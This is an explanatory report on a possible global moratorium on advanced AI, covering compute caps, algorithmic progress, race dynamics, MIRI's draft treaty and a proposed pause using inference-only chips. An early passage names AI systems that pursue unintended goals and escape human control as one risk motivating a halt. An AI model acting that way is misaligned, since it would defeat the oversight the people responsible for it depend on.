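# A global moratorium on advanced AI: scenarios, verification and the effect on forecasts

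## What a moratorium would have to stop, and what makes one credible

A moratorium on advanced AI is an agreement to stop developing AI beyond a stated limit, for a fixed term or until some condition holds. The limit is usually meant to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which over 30,000 people signed. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

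The argument for delay is mostly that it would give more time to prepare. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) names four dangers: AI systems that pursue unintended goals and escape human control, people who use AI to design bioweapons or attack infrastructure, an arms race that ends in war, and a small group that uses AI to entrench its own power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adds economic shock, especially rapid job losses. Many AI researchers share such worries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from over 2,700 of them, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of a permanent loss of human control.

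Opponents answer that a delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) quotes estimates that these could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objects that a country that paused alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Enforcing a halt also raises concerns about concentrated power. Barnett and colleagues, who favour building the capacity for a halt, concede that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but they argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more intrusive measures, if that were possible at all.

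### Compute, algorithms and labour

Developers make AI more capable by using more compute, finding better algorithms, and putting more research labour into finding them. Compute means the processing that AI chips do, or the stock of chips that can do it. Training data also matters, and many analysts count it separately.

Most proposals try to limit compute, because it is the input that a government can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for starting there: frontier AI needs enormous amounts of compute, large installations are easy to notice, a state can withhold chips from a developer but not a published idea, inspectors can measure processing power, and few firms make the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands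 produces. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an account by advocates of a halt, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. It also reports that a single H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and used about as much power as an American home. The largest data centres held hundreds of thousands of such chips, which makes them big enough for satellites to find.

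It is uncertain how long this will stay true. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately plan for a world in which developers can spread one training run across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to watch small data centres as well as large ones. The UN board warns of smuggled chips and of developers who rent capacity in another country.

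Algorithmic progress is much harder to stop. It lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly the compute needed falls. One estimate is a factor of three a year for the main stage of training, and estimates for the whole process range from 3.5 to 10. If a treaty froze the size of training runs and the factor of three continued, after five years a permitted run would achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much compute at the start.

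That is probably too pessimistic, since research on algorithms uses compute too. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A limit on chips would therefore slow the search for algorithms to some degree, but would not end it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) reports an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. This is why he wants a halt to restrict research as well as chips, and why Finke says that a cap on training compute would not by itself pause AI development.

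The labour behind this research is scarce for now. Scher's rough estimate is that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to the frontier, few enough for an inspectorate to track. But AI systems now do part of the work, and anyone who holds a copy of such a system can run more copies. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, this lets progress speed up with no growth in compute or human staff once each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. Freezing compute and staff makes progress fade if the gain is below the threshold, but above it capabilities could accelerate despite the freeze until something else ran short, quite possibly the compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues stress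 that both numbers are shaky, but a treaty that limited only compute growth might stop working once the threshold is crossed.

### What the parties could agree to

The strictest agreement is a halt, which stops development beyond a stated limit. Barnett and colleagues describe one version that would stop production of new AI chips worldwide. Rivals could check it without inspecting anyone's computations, because cutting-edge chip plants are large, costly and few. It would not remove the chips already in use.

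A slowdown lets development continue at a limited pace, for example under a compute cap that the parties raise in steps. A ban on one capability leaves most AI work alone and forbids, say, systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Such a ban is in one way the hardest option because, as Finke points out, nobody yet has a definition of these capability levels that would withstand a developer determined to get around it.

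Finke compares pauses that end on a fixed date with conditional pauses, which end when the parties judge that some test has been met. A fixed date is unambiguous, but it isn't tied to whether the danger has passed, and a company that expects no renewal can use the pause to prepare for rapid development afterwards. A condition such as progress in safety research tracks the danger better, but the parties may dispute whether it has been met. Finke recommends combining the two. The parties would agree to five years of limits, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not accept the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

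Any agreement also has to specify which stage of AI work it covers. Training creates a model. Post-training changes a finished model, for instance by rewarding it for better reasoning. Inference is running the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. If a dangerous model already exists, a limit on training new ones would not stop people from using it, so governments would have to control inference.

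Using more inference can also raise a model's capability. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that ten times more inference on a task is worth about five times more training compute. By that rule, 10,000 times more inference is worth roughly 600 times more training compute, so a model trained well under a legal compute limit could perform like one trained well over it. However, many techniques stop helping beyond some amount of inference, and the user pays for the extra inference on every task. Still, a developer can use the answers produced with heavy inference to train the next model, which then produces answers of similar quality with much less.

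Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and similar instruments apply to training compute and impose no requirements on inference. He rates twenty mechanisms that might fill this gap, and some commercial technology already exists for most of them. None is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself and wants to cheat, which is the case that matters for a treaty between great powers.

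### Why rivals who prefer restraint may still race

Suppose two countries each choose between holding back and racing, without knowing what the other will do. Racing means moving faster but less safely. If a rushed system escapes control, both countries suffer, whoever built it.

| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A holds back | They stay roughly level and safer; both wait for the benefits | B probably takes the lead; A falls behind and still bears the risk from B's rushed system |
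| Country A races | A probably takes the lead; both bear the risk from A's rushed system | Neither can count on the lead; both face the greatest danger |

Both countries may prefer the top-left box to the bottom-right one and still end up in the bottom right. If the lead is attractive enough, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, conclude from a model of this kind that two countries can get stuck where neither gains by changing course alone, though both would gain by changing together.

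*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that this is the wrong game for modelling a race to superintelligence. If the danger is serious enough, A's best response to a rival who holds back is to hold back too, because taking the lead is not worth the added risk of catastrophe. Racing makes sense for A only if the rival races. The paper calls this a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on how much each side fears that the other will race.

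Which game the countries are playing depends on how bad they think catastrophe would be compared with the value of the lead. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The case for racing is strongest when A is certain to win unless catastrophe strikes. Even then, if winning is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0, a government that values catastrophe at −6 should not race alone, because the expected value is slightly negative (0.85 − 0.15 × 6 = −0.05). A government that values catastrophe at −2 should race. The 15% is a judgement drawn from expert surveys, and governments will act on their own perception of the risk.

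Their model also shows that countries can face different incentives. Rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other may see a last chance to overtake. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months, which doesn't clearly fit either case.

All of this assumes that both countries think they are in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) casts doubt on this, since only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence so far. But Roussel and colleagues note that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A nervous rival may mistake a company's plan for government policy.

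### Two senses of credibility

A "credible" moratorium may mean one in which each party has good reason to believe the others will comply. It may also mean one that is likely enough, and would have a large enough effect, for forecasters of AI progress to give it weight.

Verification bears most directly on compliance. The UN board says it can detect breaches, deter them, and let an honest party prove its honesty. Harack and colleagues argue that without verification, states may be unable to reach deals they would otherwise want. They point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new ways of verifying missiles helped to make possible. How much verification must achieve depends on the states' incentives. In a trust dilemma, reliable evidence that the rival is holding back may be enough, since each side then wants to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would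 still gain by cheating, so it must also expect a timely response if it cheats.

The first difficulty is that the time available to respond to a breach may shrink as a moratorium goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formally models a pause during which compute keeps growing, so that a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. This shortens the response window, the period in which the other party can still act before a breach becomes decisive. Inspections that gave ample warning in the first year might give too little in the third. Warning could be short even if the cheater had to build from nothing, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, according to Finke. A secret run on chips already installed could leave less warning.

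Countries that comply must also be willing to act when another cheats. In the pessimistic case that Finke assumes, no signatory can switch off another's chips, and countries comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that caught a rival cheating could impose sanctions, go to the UN Security Council or resume its own development. Each option has drawbacks, and resuming development would revive the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. If the cheater expects its rival to hesitate, good monitoring will document the breach but do little to deter it.

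A forecaster has to estimate how likely governments are to sign a moratorium, how long it would last, and how much it would slow progress while in force. A treaty that is almost impossible to cheat on could still deserve little weight in a forecast because nobody will sign it, while a vague pledge without inspections might be quite likely but barely delay AGI.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Expert estimates gathered by the UN board for verification built into chips ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Someone who expects AGI within a couple of years should therefore give little weight to agreements that need such hardware, and rather more to crude measures that governments could check now, such as closing chip plants. A moratorium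 also needs political support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that its drafters believe would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it at once, but they say the political will to do so does not yet exist.

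## The MIRI draft agreement: a cap on training compute

In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft of an agreement to halt AI development. Its fifteen articles would forbid large training runs, put nearly all AI chips under inspection and ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. The drafters mainly want to prevent superintelligence. They also want development to stop before it reaches AGI, because an AGI that could do AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

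The idea of an international compute cap predates the MIRI draft. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. Governments would meet at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved. Miotti's draft left it to later negotiations to create an inspection agency, and it did not ban research. The MIRI draft kept the figure of 10²⁴ and set out how governments might find the chips and what they would have to do about algorithms.

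### A coalition led by two governments

The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. The Council would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and update the technical limits, and either Council member could veto its decisions. The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

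The drafters give these two countries so much power because they think no agreement could work without them. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spread power more widely. It accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has the same FLOP limits, but its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. A majority of that council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site. Under MIRI's agreement a challenge inspection needs consensus, so the United States or China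 could block one on its own territory. This probably makes the agreement easier for both to sign, but each would depend heavily on its own intelligence services to catch the other cheating.

### The thresholds

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the code, data and expected FLOP in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
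| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that already exists | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded this cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download many of these models, and no government could recall the copies, so people could go on using them. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant to stop people from improving them much.

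The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also say nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They therefore set the cap below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 algorithms, with some margin for better ones.

The cap does not restrict inference on existing models. The drafters accepted this because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that those models could speed up AI research much. That judgement is becoming outdated, given the gains in research productivity that Cunningham and colleagues estimated a year later.

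### Registering and concentrating the chips

To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. The agreement covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Members would have 120 days to find every such cluster, register it and bring it into a declared facility. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

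Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre would normally stay where it is and admit inspectors, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips did only permitted work, and owners would have to switch off any that inspectors could not check.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could limit yearly chip production. Without a limit, a member might legally build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

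The drafters' timetable casts some doubt on the 120-day deadline. They expect governments to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but clusters of between 16 and 100 chips could take two years. Most AI chips are in large clusters, so the great majority would be monitored quickly. But a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those two years, enough to train a model of roughly the same scale as gpt-oss-120B with today's algorithms. Such a model would breach the agreement but pose little danger.

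Larger secret stocks would matter more. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If 10,000 of these stayed hidden and someone used them together, they would reach the cap in a little over a day and 500 times the cap in about 19 months. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find a single site of this size, but is less sure about sites with 1,000 chips.

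### How algorithmic progress erodes the cap

Suppose that a capability takes C FLOP to train today, that the cap is K, and that improved methods divide the compute needed by r every year. After t years the capability takes C/rᵗ FLOP. Setting this equal to K and solving for t gives the time until developers could reach the capability legally:

t = ln(C/K) / ln(r)

How long MIRI's cap would delay a capability that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the cap, depends on the estimate of r.

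The drafters assume r = 3, which they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of past models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists other estimates close to this, including a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says it believes that the compute needed falls several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more. A rate of 6 is a middle value in that range. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

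The highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in which one calculation gives a median of 16× per year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (r) | Basis | Years until a 500-fold gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 5.7 |
| 6 | Middle value in the range from Epoch AI | 3.5 |
| 16 | MIRI, median for catch-up progress | 2.2 |
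| 60 | MIRI, high estimate for catch-up progress | 1.5 |

Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's capability falls. Reproducing a capability is probably easier than reaching a new one, because developers know that it is possible and can often train on the stronger model's answers. The rates of 16 and 60 therefore help estimate how soon someone could rebuild today's best models under the cap, but they are a poor guide to when someone could train a model under the cap with new capabilities.

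The figures are very uncertain even as estimates of catch-up. The post gives an expected rate of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200. At the rates in that interval, the 500-fold gap would close in 1.2 to 9 years. One reader objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests or to have seen the questions during training, and that they more often have reasoning training. The author replied that reasoning training is a genuine algorithmic advance, but conceded that such models may be using extra inference in place of training compute, which would make the comparison misleading.

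The result depends much more on r than on C. If the capability needed ten times the assumed compute, the cap would hold for another 2.1 years at r = 3, but only about seven more months at r = 60. This matters for AGI because its C is unknown.

If the technical body relied on lowering the cap, at r = 3 it would have to cut it to a third of its previous level every year. After a little over four years the cap would be 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week. Governments would then have to police small clusters that the agreement now leaves alone. The drafters expect that, if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

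### Whether a halt would slow algorithmic progress

The formula assumes that r stays the same after a halt, which seems unlikely because researchers could no longer run large experiments and would be legally barred from much of their work. How much the loss of compute would slow them depends on whether better algorithms help equally at every scale.

Analysts usually assume that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. They cannot observe A directly, so they attribute to it any growth in capability that T does not explain. Under this assumption, a cap fixes T, but capability can still rise as A rises.

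*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges the assumption. It finds that developers of the largest models became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of smaller models saw gains much closer to the rate of hardware improvement. Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, and illustrate this with an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. Here better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If a cap holds T at K, capability can never rise above K × K, however good the algorithms become, so algorithmic progress would eventually stop eroding the cap.

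Researchers may also need large experiments to discover new methods. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an innovation that is very valuable in large models may look modest in small ones, so researchers could overlook it in small experiments. On this view, limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* found little sign of one kind of scale dependence. It estimated that newer methods had a negligible effect on the scaling exponents, the numbers that describe how quickly performance improves as models and datasets grow, although it says that methods could change these exponents in theory. The two papers measure different things, so this result doesn't refute the later one, but it is a reason not to rely on the most favourable model.

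Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may not predict what would happen under a cap. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were buying more compute every year. A cap would give them good reason to look for methods that work well with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and they might find more of them than before.

The agreement would leave them some means to do so. A lab with 16 H100s could complete about fifty runs of 10²² FLOP a year without seeking approval. Around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less hardware than that to develop. A halt would probably lower r, but nobody has measured by how much, and it would be rash to assume that progress would stop without a ban on research.

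### Why the drafters ban research, and what it would cost

MIRI's drafters want a halt that could last for decades. A fixed cap would keep the capability in the example out of reach for twenty years only if algorithmic efficiency improved by no more than about 36% a year, compared with 200% a year at r = 3. The ban therefore has to stop most algorithmic progress.

The drafters also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another such advance could weaken the cap with little warning. Researchers might also develop a different kind of AI that needs few chips, which a compute cap would hardly restrict.

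The ban covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on spreading a training run across many sites and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but it would be illegal to carry out, fund, teach or publish the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

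The drafters concede that this is a broad ban within AI. It may have to be broader still if Epoch AI is right that most of the measured progress could come from better training data. MIRI's definition of training methods already includes choosing and generating data, so the ban could cover this work. But many ordinary applications also need good data, and it would be hard to tell which improvements in data help only those applications.

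Restrictions on research are harder to verify than restrictions on chips, because a few people with a new idea may need only common hardware. The drafters propose to interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of a group that size. But top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

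The thresholds offer an indirect check on banned research. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of such research. The technical body could also test the resulting models. If models trained with the same compute kept getting better, it would know that algorithmic progress was continuing. Testing would catch developers who submit to inspection, but it would miss a secret project, which would not send in its models.

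In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He was not sure that interviews, auditors and whistleblowers would be enough. He also warned that tracking people works only while people do most of the research. If AI systems took over the research, inspectors would need to know whether anyone, anywhere, was running a model to improve AI, which looks much harder.

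The ban would also restrict scientific freedom more than any other part of the agreement. Governments would decide which ideas researchers may publish or teach, and would punish those who disobeyed. In the United States this raises constitutional problems. Since 1946 American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works outside government. The courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech, and Scher concludes that the constitutional position is still ambiguous. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court.

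The drafters call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend the ban as necessary. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument holds only if superintelligence is close enough and its developers could control it. For someone who thinks it is decades away, the ban would mean a definite loss of freedom now to prevent a possible loss much later.

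### Countries that stay outside

To encourage countries to join, the coalition would let members buy AI chips and use its computing clusters for approved purposes, and it would help poorer countries with the costs. Non-members would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members and, if necessary, impose sanctions on them.

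This would have more effect over time, because chips wear out and become obsolete, and a country that could neither buy nor make new ones would lose its computing capacity. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks no one else could produce state-of-the-art AI chips.

Researchers can move between countries more easily than chip factories can. Members would therefore forbid their citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere, discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to certain countries, and pay former AI developers to do safer work. MIRI acknowledges that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could still eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects that a country with few chips would need many years to do this. That expectation is more plausible if discovering algorithms requires scale, which is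 disputed, as described above.

### Enforcement

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, which would be due within five days. If the Council approved a challenge inspection, inspectors would get access within 24 hours. These periods are short for arms control, and might be short enough for a long training run to be stopped before it finished, since even 100,000 H100s would need about two months to reach 500 times the cap.

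If someone continued regardless, members could take what the draft calls protective actions. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them with military force. A government that did so would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

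The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, because no one knows how much training compute is dangerous. It requires any response to be proportionate, but a company could exceed the limits with a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and governments might disagree sharply about what response would be proportionate.

These threats are more believable against a small state than against China or the United States. Because the Council acts by consensus, either country could probably stop it from finding a violation. The other would then have to decide alone whether to attack the AI infrastructure of a nuclear power, with little reason to trust that power's earlier promise not to retaliate. It could instead leave the agreement and resume development.

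Under the draft, a member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. But a government determined to race might ignore these duties, and MIRI acknowledges that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each of the two powers permanently disable the other's clusters, but did not include them in the draft.

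The drafters also considered a stricter agreement that would remove existing chips and close the factories, so that a cheater would first have to rebuild the whole supply chain. They decided against it because it would give up the benefits of current AI. Their version leaves the chips in place and relies on inspectors to notice misuse and on governments to act quickly.

### The path to adoption

The drafters expect governments to adopt the agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, perhaps promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would start to track chips and develop verification methods. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would then negotiate binding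 limits and test the inspections together before the full agreement took effect. The world would use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe, and the limits would stay until governments judged it safe.

This sequence would let the two governments build trust before they took on demanding commitments, but it would take time. Scher warned that a government expecting inspectors in a year might set up a secret data centre before they came. Meanwhile, chips would spread further, and AI systems might take over more of the research. The drafters claim that the design would suffice if adopted immediately, but they warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. MIRI repeated this warning when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. By then the draft's thresholds, based on the algorithms of mid-2025, were about a year old.

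The other obstacle is a lack of political will. According to MIRI, as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. MIRI hopes that an alarming accident, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger could change this quickly. If that change took three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would start with much of its margin gone. At r = 3, the capability that needs 500 times the cap today would need only about 19 times the cap by then, and the agreement would keep it out of reach for 2.7 years instead of 5.7.

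## The hardwired pause: chips that run models but cannot train them

MIRI's agreement depends heavily on inspectors. A working paper published in early October 2026 by 26 researchers from universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada proposes changing the chips themselves. Under what they call a hardwired pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. People could go on using AI, but for perhaps ten years nobody would train a more capable system.

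Several of the authors have since explained the plan in public. Krueger (2026) claims in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that the plan requires neither trust in China nor serious damage to the American economy. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus. They also wrote *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* with the economist Barry Eichengreen, which argues that a pause is feasible and sustainable. Mint published the English text.

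The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident the other is pausing too. This is the trust dilemma described earlier.

### Replacing the chips

The pause would begin by halting production of training-capable chips, the kind that Nvidia sells for large data centres. According to Barnett and colleagues, governments could do this by restricting equipment and materials, inspecting chip plants, permitting only authorised designs, or shutting plants down and verifying that they stay shut.

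Governments would also have to find and register the chips already in use. Fithian expects tax records to help, because a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment has a strong reason to report the purchase. Krueger says governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. Owners could keep using the chips for inference, but they would have to set them up so that training is difficult and let inspectors check that none takes place.

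Meanwhile, factories would start making inference-only chips. As these became available, owners would retire their old chips, until few remained that could train a frontier model.

### What an inference-only chip would lack

A language model consists largely of weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. During inference, a chip leaves the weights unchanged. It combines them with the user's text, one layer of the model at a time, to produce the next piece of the answer.

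Training starts with the same calculation, then compares the result with the desired one. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes every weight slightly, and the process repeats many times. The chip therefore has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass, store a correction for each weight, and overwrite the weights. In a large run, chips also have to communicate constantly. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip must share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin.

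Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. A designer could try this by, for instance, leaving out support for the backward pass, storing the weights in memory that the chip cannot overwrite, or making the links between chips too slow for a large training run.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so an engineer may be able to build the backward pass out of operations meant for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that people could probably repurpose some current inference chips without much effort, and cites a blog post in which someone did so with Amazon's Inferentia. Future chips would have to be made deliberately bad at training, although some existing ones may already be unsuitable for it because they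 perform operations in a fixed order. Slow links between chips would only partly help, because a large model may need several chips even for inference.

The paper claims only that the chips would be impractical for training. How inefficient they must be depends on how many there are. If each inference-only chip trained at 1% of the speed of a normal chip, and the work could be spread across many of them, a million would be equivalent to 10,000 normal chips. Even a hundredfold slowdown might therefore not make training impractical for a country with a large fleet.

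Manufacturers have a commercial reason to build chips that are poor at training but good at decoding, the stage of inference that generates the answer. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, point out that mainstream AI chips combine enormous computing power with too little memory to hold a modern model. Decoding needs more memory and less computing power. But prefill, the earlier stage in which the model processes the user's prompt, needs much more computing power than decoding. According to Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium*, Amazon has found that Trainium, a chip it designed for training, is excellent at prefill. Inspectors would have to look hardest at prefill chips, because a good one has much of what someone would want for secretly training a model.

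### Models fixed in silicon

The strictest kind of inference-only chip can run only one model. The manufacturer builds the model's weights and architecture (the arrangement of its layers and calculations) into the circuits, so changing a built-in weight requires a new chip.

The company Taalas has already made such a chip, the HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. According to the newsletter article *Hardwired*, the chip stores the weights permanently in its transistors and so avoids moving them in and out of separate memory, which uses most of the energy in ordinary AI chips. Taalas claims that the HC1 draws about 200 watts and generates about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had published an independent test of these figures when the article appeared.

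The HC1 does not show that the method works for frontier models. One chip holds the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips at the same density.

The HC1 also has writable memory for adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Someone could change the model's behavior by training an adapter on other hardware and loading it. A treaty could require chips without this memory, but then developers would lose a way to repair the model. If users discovered a dangerous flaw after factories had shipped a million chips, the owners might have to filter the model's answers or throw the chips away.

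Few customers want model-specific chips now because frontier models go out of date so quickly. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a pause to make the chips more attractive. That seems right if buyers believe the pause will last. A company that expects it to collapse within two years has little reason to buy chips tied to an old model. But companies that did buy them would have a financial interest in keeping the pause going.

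### The supply chain as a means of enforcement

A government cannot easily make advanced AI chips alone. Only ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Eichengreen and colleagues add that refined rare earths and high-purity quartz come from only a few places, and they propose controls on rare earths and lithography machines as well as on the chips. Shipping one EUV machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a $400 million machine is much easier to trace than a $40,000 purchase.

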